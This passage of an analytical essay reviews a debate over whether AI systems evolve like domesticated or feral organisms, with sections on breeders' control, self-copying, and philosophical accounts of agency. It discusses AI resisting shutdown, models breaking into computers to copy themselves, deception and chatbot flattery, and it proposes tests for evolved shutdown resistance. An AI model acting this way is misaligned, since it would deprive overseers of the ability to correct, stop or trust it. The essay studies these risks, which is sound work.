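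On this view, one can say that AI systems manipulate people into copying them, but this explains nothing further. One could also say that the genes of cocker spaniels trick breeders into copying them by producing floppy ears, but the breeders' liking for floppy ears already explains why such dogs are common.

Domesticated AI could still be dangerous if its breeders wanted it to be. An army could breed AI for killing, just as people have bred dogs for fighting. Boudry and Friederich also agree with Hendrycks about what would happen if AI went feral, reproducing without human control and competing for computing power and money. They cite a scenario by the computer scientist Pedro Domingos in which millions of robots fight inside a walled jungle for control of the factory that builds them. After many generations, Boudry and Friederich would expect the robots to strive for dominance and resist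 being switched off.

The harder case is a competitive market, which may produce results that no company intended. Boudry and Friederich reply that flying became much safer while airlines competed, because passengers care about safety, regulators enforce it and accidents ruin reputations. They acknowledge that AI has far more uses than an aeroplane and that its developers understand it less well. Still, farmers' ignorance of genetics did not make crops more selfish, although breeding sometimes went wrong and produced poisonous potatoes.

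The comparison with flying helps only with faults that customers can see. Customers notice a crash, but they may keep using an assistant that only seems useful. Hendrycks lists seeming useful among the traits that selection could favour, and chatbots' flattery shows how this can happen. Human selection can therefore produce harmful behaviour that nobody chose, though flattery is very different from a drive to survive.

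### How much control breeders have

Müller and colleagues doubt that domestication is a safe model for AI. People bred cattle for milk and sugar beet for sugar, and neither trait helps an organism escape. AI developers select for cognitive ability, which may help a system deceive them. Boudry answers that chess programs have become far stronger than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control, and that a desire for dominance must come from deliberate programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection.

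The chess example is weaker than it looks because, as Boudry and Friederich note, a chess program has no conception of what it is, how it was trained or how it affects the world. They expect developers to build systems that do understand these things, because such systems will be more useful. Skill at chess is little evidence of whether a system with that understanding would stay under control.

Another dispute is over who does the selecting. Anyone can copy and change a model with public weights, and Müller and colleagues think that so many users, companies and criminals with different aims look more like an ecology than a farm. Boudry replies that medieval farmers also bred crops without a central plan, and that breeders with different tastes should produce different kinds of AI rather than one selfish kind. This is a good reply as long as people still decide which models get copied, but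 it doesn't rule out the spread of a trait that many of them reward without meaning to.

In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry add that breeders can judge a complex AI only by its behaviour and may miss rare but catastrophic failures. Suppose that a model does something disastrous once in every 100,000 tasks. The chance that a test of 10,000 tasks reveals nothing is

(1 − 1/100,000)^10,000 ≈ 90%

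but the model will fail about ten times in its first million tasks after release. This is a serious problem for anyone who relies on testing, although it would be just as serious for a model with no ancestors.

Müller and colleagues argue that imperfect attempts to stop AI from reproducing would favour the variants that evade them, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. They conclude that human control over AI reproduction must be complete. Boudry accepts that feral AI would be hard to eradicate but expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, in which neither side wins permanently. Resistance in bacteria depends on mutation, however. Boudry and Friederich point out that most computer viruses don't mutate, and exact copies of a weight file wouldn't either.

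Runaway AI would also start out with the traits people had bred into it. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of animals and plants that have returned to the wild, notes that domestication can limit an organism's ability to thrive there, but that some thrive anyway. One reader of Boudry's essay observed that feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than to bite them. How long a runaway model kept such traits would depend on how quickly its copies changed and what helped them spread.

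The two sides agree more on policy than on predictions. Müller and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle, under which lack of full certainty is no reason to delay affordable measures against serious harm. Boudry thinks self-replicating AI agents should probably be banned outright. One can support such a ban without believing that current models are evolving towards selfishness, just as one can forbid the release of a laboratory virus that has not yet infected anyone.

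### Self-copying that did not evolve

According to The Brighter Side of News, the PNAS paper said in April that no known agent could fully replicate itself. In their July reply, Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems replicated without being explicitly prompted to, and others in which models broke into computers and copied themselves there. They acknowledge that this ability is "not yet a consequence of evolution". It came from training and the software around the models.

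This makes the danger more immediate but weakens the argument from heredity. If a model can copy itself without belonging to an evolved population, its ability to do so is not evidence that selection has favoured self-copying. Deception need not be a sign of selection either. Boudry attributes much of the deceptive behaviour of current models to their training on human writing, because a model placed in a story about a rogue AI will tend to continue the story. Even if this is right, some danger remains, because a model with access to real computers could act out the story and make real copies of itself.

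Boudry and Friederich say that an AI which hides its selfishness from its breeders must already be selfish, so the deception cannot explain where the selfishness came from. They are right that explaining the evolution of selfishness this way would be circular. But selfishness could have another source. According to the instrumental convergence argument, an AI might protect itself because it can't finish its task if someone switches it off. Boudry considers this argument weak and speculative. If it holds, it applies even to a single model with no offspring.

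### Mules and viruses

In biology, too, heredity and agency can occur separately. A mule looks for food and avoids danger, but it normally leaves no offspring. A virus particle outside a cell does almost nothing, yet viruses evolve quickly. Hintze mentions the even plainer example of bus timetables, which planners often improve with genetic algorithms by varying them and keeping the best ones. A timetable produced this way can descend from many earlier ones, but it doesn't pursue any goal.

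| | Steers towards outcomes | Has varied offspring that selection can act on |
|---|---|---|
| Mule | Yes | Normally no |
| Virus | Hardly | Yes |
| Bus timetable in a genetic algorithm | No | Yes, if a program copies it |
| Network trained to play Breakout | Yes, within the game | No |

The mule does owe its agency to evolution, since selection shaped its parents' species over millions of years. But the comparison with DNA tends to merge the question of whether an individual has evolved ancestors with the question of whether it can have offspring, and the second is irrelevant to whether it is an agent now. Evolution may be how the individual became an agent, but gradient descent can also produce one, since it can teach a single network to steer the paddle in Breakout.

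Heredity matters more for explaining which goals are common. Almost all animals protect themselves because their ancestors did, and animals that didn't left fewer descendants. Without that history, an agent might have any goal its training encouraged, including one it could reach only by being switched off. *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge’s Book* argues that computers cannot succeed humans unless they learn to replicate themselves without our help and keep getting better at it. This may be a reasonable condition for replacing us as one species replaces another, but it is too strict a condition for doing great harm, since a single system that never reproduced could still pursue a destructive goal.

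Evolution might become less important as AI becomes more capable. Boudry and Friederich ask why a superintelligent AI would leave its future to blind selection when it could design its own successors. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) distinguishes evolution directed by agents from both Darwinian and Lamarckian evolution. In agent-directed evolution, the existing AI's goals would largely determine what its successors are like, but this would not explain where the first goals came from.

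### Three accounts of agency

Philosophers disagree about whether steering towards outcomes is enough for agency. On Patrick Butlin's fairly undemanding account, systems that learn by reinforcement meet plausible conditions for a minimal kind of agency, because they interact with an environment and learn to do what brings better results. Butlin adds that systems that also use a model of their environment to look ahead may be able to act for reasons.

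Language agents, which combine a language model with tools, memory and a loop that feeds results back to the model, are harder to classify. A model that only predicts text can describe a purposeful person without having a purpose itself. But developers also train many models by reinforcement on tasks such as repairing software, where the result of an action affects what the model learns. On an account like Butlin's, this history of learning from results matters, regardless of whether the weights have descendants. The relevant evidence would be whether the system changes its actions when they stop working, and whether its training rewarded it for what its actions achieved or only for resembling human text.

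Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, ask for more. They hold that an autonomous agent must meet three conditions:

- **Individuality.** The agent is a product of its own activity. A language model is not, and its activity does not even affect it directly.
- **Normativity.** The agent generates its own norms or goals, whereas a language model does not.
- **Interactional asymmetry.** The agent is the origin and lasting source of its dealings with the environment. Language models partly fail this condition.

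An animal illustrates the first two. It eats to keep its body going, and food is good for it because it would die without any. A language model's weights stay the same whether it gives an excellent answer or a terrible one. Barandiaran and Almendros call such a system a "library-that-talks", which can carry out purposeful tasks without having the purpose itself. They also criticise writers who dismiss language models as trivial statistical machines.

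This account shifts the comparison with DNA from the stored information to the system that uses it. A genome is not an agent either. It belongs to an organism that feeds itself, repairs its own DNA and can die. Heritable weights would be a counterpart to the genome but not to the organism. Software that ran for months and started its own tasks would come closer to meeting the third condition. To meet the other two, a system would have to sustain itself through its own actions and have goals that arise from the need to do so. An AI that earned money to pay for its own servers, and changed its weights when its income fell, would be a much better candidate for agency than one that only copied its weight file.

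The biologist Johannes Jaeger sets a stricter standard in *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry* (2023). Organisms manufacture themselves: their parts produce the whole, which in turn produces and maintains the parts. Jaeger argues that natural agency requires this circular organisation and that the architecture of current AI is too flat to allow it, however large the models become. An algorithm gets its goals from outside, and its software is separate from the hardware that runs it. Jaeger therefore recommends avoiding the term "AI agent".

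On this view, the comparison with DNA fails on agency because a genome helps make the machinery that reads it and a weight file does not. No purposeful behaviour by a language model would change Jaeger's conclusion; only a machine that continually made and repaired its own parts could. Showing that AI replicates with outside help does not refute this view, but the standard of independence should not be too high either. Hintze notes that no known organism builds itself entirely from scratch. Humans, for example, need a mate to reproduce and must get some amino acids from food.

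Jaeger's account may be right about what distinguishes organisms from algorithms, but it is little help in judging whether an AI is dangerous. An AI that kept finding new ways to stop people from switching it off would pose the same practical problem whether or not it was an agent in Jaeger's sense.

### Testing for evolved selfishness

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, support the distinction between breeders and ecosystems but object that regulators cannot apply it without measurements. They propose assessing whether the whole system around a model can evolve, as well as what the model can do. This would require establishing what gets copied, how the copies differ, and who or what determines which copies persist.

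Showing that selfishness had evolved would take more evidence. Suppose researchers followed a family of models over many generations and tested how strongly each resisted being switched off. They would need to find that successors tended to share this trait with their predecessors, and that models with more of it left more successors because of it, not because they also happened to write better code. The trait would also have to increase despite retraining. Boudry expects the opposite, because AI companies respond to deceptive behaviour by training later models against it. The two terms of the Price equation correspond to selection and the changes made by retraining, so researchers could in principle estimate both from the same records.

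Researchers would also have to rule out explanations that don't involve heredity. If a model resists being switched off only when this would interrupt its task, the resistance is probably a means to finishing the task. Telling the model that another system will complete the work should then remove the resistance. If the resistance appears mainly in situations that resemble stories about rogue AI, imitation is more likely, and describing the situation in neutral terms should weaken it. If selection had produced a drive to avoid shutdown for its own sake, the resistance should survive both changes. The researchers would still need records of the model's ancestors to tell such a drive from one produced by a single round of training.
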